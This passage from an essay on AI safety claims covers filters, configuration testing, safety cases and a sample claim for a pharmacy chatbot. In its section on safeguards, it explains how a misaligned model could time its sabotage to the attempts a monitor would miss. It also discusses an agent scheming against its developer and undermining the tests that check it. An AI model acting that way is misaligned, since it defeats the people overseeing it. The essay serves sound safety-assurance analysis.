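*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) also found that each model has built-in tendencies regardless of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama treated permission to override a security rule as a narrow exception, while Claude Haiku and DeepSeek tended to treat such permission as an order. Qwen 3 already behaved as the researchers wanted, and further instructions made its behavior worse.

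These tendencies belong to the weights, but they are tendencies to respond to prompts in certain ways. Knowing them helps a developer predict the effect of a new prompt, but the model's behavior still depends on the prompt.

Gringras also estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is too wide to show whether a model has a general level of safety that carries over from one kind of test to another, so the estimate is a poor basis for approving a deployment on a single score.

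### Safeguards around an uncooperative model

A whole-system safety claim often relies on a monitor or filter to catch the model's errors. A capable, misaligned model may work against these safeguards.

If a model attempts sabotage in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses a random 5% of attempts, sabotage succeeds in 1 of every 20,000 tasks. But if the model can tell which attempts the monitor would miss, and makes only those at the same rate, sabotage succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. Testing the monitor on ordinary examples of sabotage would give the same 5% miss rate in both cases.

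So a safety claim about the system depends on the model being unable or unwilling to defeat its safeguards, which is a claim about the weights. This is the best reason to keep evaluating models separately. A defender of whole-system claims can accept this, since the weights are part of the system, but it rules out judging the product only by counting bad outputs, without examining the model.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cautiously assumes the worst about the model. It presents a draft safety argument for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write its product code. RobotCorp's code checks have to work against an agent that programs at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the entire review process, and can spread an attack over many separate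 changes. The paper also considers whether the agent could make the evidence unreliable, since testing tools it helped to write might share its blind spots.

### Three hard cases

The word "aligned" causes trouble when the model and the system around it come apart. The table applies it to three such cases.

| Case | Is the model aligned? | Is the system aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound weights under a bad prompt | Yes, if the prompt misled it | No |
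| Unsound weights behind a good filter | No | No, though it may be safe |
| The same weights in two configurations | The same answer for both | A separate answer for each |

Suppose the prompt for a landlord's chatbot gives the wrong deadline for disputing a charge. The chatbot will mislead people even if the model's weights are sound. If the prompt instead gives the true deadline and tells the model to lie about it, a model that obeys is partly at fault, because a model with sound weights should resist such an instruction. The prompt lines that xAI blamed for Grok's Hitler posts fall somewhere between these two cases, since they neither gave the model false information nor asked for hatred.

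*AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a good filter that lets a system output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Even a clever model can't do much with those two answers, and the credit for that belongs to the engineer who restricted the output. That seems right for such a narrow output, but a chat product's filter has to let ordinary prose through.

Suppose unsound weights produce harmful answers to 10% of sensitive requests, and a filter misses 1% of those answers. Users get harmful answers to 0.1% of sensitive requests. Sound weights with no filter might have exactly the same rate. The two products look equally good in a test, but they differ a lot when something breaks:

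| Filter status | Unsound weights with filter | Sound weights without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working on all requests | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Off for 1% of requests | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Off for all requests | 10% | 0.1% |

Filters sometimes fail. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, were missing classifiers. It is fair to call the filtered product safe in its tested use as long as the filter works. Calling it aligned would suggest that the good behavior comes from the model, and a buyer might then think the filter is safe to remove.

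Anthropic sells the same weights in two configurations, Fable and Mythos, and this practice may become more common. According to *AI #132 Part 2*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage has predicted that gaps in capability will increasingly come from restrictions, computing allowances and scaffolding, and less from big differences between core models. Findings about honesty should carry over between versions that share weights better than findings about resistance to misuse.

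Better alignment does not guarantee lower risk. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but judged the overall risk higher than for previous models. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, or when someone misuses it.

### Ten flags and 1,024 configurations

The practical objection to whole-system claims is that there are too many configurations to test. Ten on-off flags can be set in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. By the formula used earlier for server faults, detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 3% takes about 770 conversations per configuration, or nearly 800,000 in all.

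For decades, software testers have had more combinations of settings than they can test. Research at NIST, the US standards agency, found that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that failures involving three or more are progressively rarer (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016, *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*). In a system with ten flags, testers can therefore aim to cover every combination of settings for any three flags instead of for all ten.

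Covering every three-way combination of settings for ten on/off flags takes few tests. The flags form 120 groups of three, each with eight possible settings, so there are 960 combinations to cover. Each test sets all ten flags and so covers 120 combinations at once. At least eight tests are needed, and LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives a set of 13 that covers all 960 combinations. In four studies of ordinary software, testing three-way combinations found roughly 90% of the bugs. Running 770 conversations for each of the 13 configurations would take about 10,000 conversations.

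A few layers need even less. If three of the ten flags control filters that can only block answers, results with all three off give a ceiling on harmful answers, and only 128 configurations remain. (This assumes that a blocked answer does no harm, which may be false for someone in crisis.)

These shortcuts don't fully answer the objection. In ordinary software, a given combination usually either triggers a bug or doesn't, while a language model may fail once in a thousand conversations. Unlike a switch, a system prompt can also be worded in endless ways, so no set of 13 tests can cover them all.

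A company can limit its safety claim to the configurations it has tested. If it fixes seven on/off flags and lets three vary, only eight configurations remain, and it can test all of them with about 6,100 conversations. Makers of self-driving cars already limit their claims in this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers assess such a car within an *operational design domain*, a specified range of conditions such as road layouts, speed limits and weather. If the domain excludes snow, the safety claim doesn't cover driving in snow.

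A safety claim about an AI product would lapse whenever the configuration left the tested range, and resume after new tests. This also partly answers the objection that system claims expire with every update. At 200 configuration changes a year, a claim about one exact configuration would last less than two days on average. If only five of those changes left the tested range, a claim about the whole range would last about ten weeks on average. Claims about weights can expire too, because someone may find a better way to draw out what the model can do.

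The reply works only if the company knows when its system has left the range. xAI apparently didn't know that it had activated old instructions for Grok. Anything not on the list therefore has to count as outside the range, and software has to compare the running system with the list.

A developer can suspend a safety claim without suspending the product. OpenAI is not going to shut down ChatGPT whenever someone edits a prompt outside the plan, but it could return to the last tested configuration or limit what the new one is allowed to do. RobotCorp's draft takes the second approach. After an update, the coding agent may propose changes but can't add them to the product until it passes its tests again.

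Companies could also abuse the idea by choosing a range of configurations that few customers get. A claim should therefore state the share of requests it covers. If it covers 60%, the other 40% run under configurations that the evidence doesn't cover.

### Safety cases and approved changes

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers start a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. They split the main claim into smaller ones, support each with evidence, and record *defeaters*, which are reasons a step in the argument might fail.

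RobotCorp's example shows why tests alone aren't enough. Its main claim is that, over three months, the coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, such as a death or a loss of more than $10 million. To show this by testing alone with 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 three-month trials without such harm, or 7,500 years of operation. The draft instead divides the allowance:

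| Source of harm | Maximum chance over three months |
|---|---|
| People misusing the agent | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| The agent's *scheming* (covertly working against the company's aims) | 1 in 40,000 |

These add up to 1 in 10,000. The draft's protection against scheming comes partly from code checks and partly from physical limits that the robot's software can't override. The draft defines the configuration as the model version, the scaffold and the agent's permissions, and requires new tests if any of them changes.

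The exercise is more useful as a template than as evidence of safety. Most of the evidence was still "to be gathered", and nobody had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. The team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on its safeguards.

A claim about a system can easily be mistaken for a claim about a model, as a safety case from Google DeepMind shows. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because doing so would require both great stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and the model didn't have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolds, memory, tools and guardrails. The safety case also didn't explain what observations would invalidate it.

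Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's case for RobotCorp and found that it assumed Google's own oversight of the model. They write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They recommend that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, with explicit conditions of use. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already provide something similar.

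Some researchers doubt that safety cases transfer easily to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that traditional safety cases rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design.

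Aviation and medicine also have procedures for changes to approved products. Under US aviation rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs more demanding approval. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorize a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without a new application.

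The medical plan is much like a claim with a tested range. The aviation rule is harder to copy for AI systems. Engineers can often work out which parts of an aircraft a change will affect, but a new line in a system prompt could affect any answer, so a company can't safely classify it as minor just by reading it.

### A sample claim

The following claim is for an invented product, a pharmacy chain's app that answers questions about medicines.

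| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | From January 4 to April 3, 2027, fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers will omit a warning that the pharmacy's leaflets mark as essential. |
| Snapshots | Main model `medchat-2026-11-02`; fallback model `medchat-small-2026-09-15`. |
| Permitted configurations | Prompt version 14 or 15; medium or high reasoning effort; memory on or off. Fixed: answer classifier version 6 and its threshold, the routing rule, leaflet search as the only tool, and one named host. Anything else is outside the claim. |
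| Uses | Adults' general questions about medicines sold without a prescription. The app sends questions about children, pregnancy, overdoses and emergencies to a pharmacist. |
| Evidence | In each of the eight permitted configurations, 5,100 test questions sent through the app, some of which trigger the fallback, with no omitted warnings. Another 510 in each with the answer classifier off, also with none. |
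| Retesting | Before any change outside the permitted list, after a failed daily check, after three confirmed omissions in a week, and before the claim expires. |
| Suspension | The app returns to the last covered configuration or, failing that, shows only the leaflet. Staff may make an emergency edit that restricts answers, and must test it within three days. |

If the test questions resemble what customers ask, the 5,100 clean results per configuration give 95% confidence that all eight rates are below 1 in 1,000. An app with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim requires, would still have about a 98% chance of failing this test, because a single omission across the eight configurations is enough to fail. A real company would probably ask more questions and allow a few omissions.

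The limit may still be too lax. If customers ask 20,000 questions a week, the claim allows almost 20 answers a week without an essential warning. The pharmacy, its regulator and its customers have to decide whether that is acceptable, because more testing can't settle it. Singhal made this point about who sets the limit.

The questions asked with the classifier off support a separate limit of 1 in 100 for unfiltered answers. These questions also guard against the second hard case, in which a good filter hides flaws in the model's weights. The daily check should include an answer that the classifier is certain to block, so that staff notice if the classifier stops running. The check probably wouldn't catch a routing fault that affected 0.8% of requests.

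The pharmacy can't establish everything it relies on, because it can't confirm that the host serves the named snapshot or protect the weights from theft. The developer would have to make claims about both, as well as about the model's most dangerous capabilities and how it behaves under prompts the pharmacy would never write.
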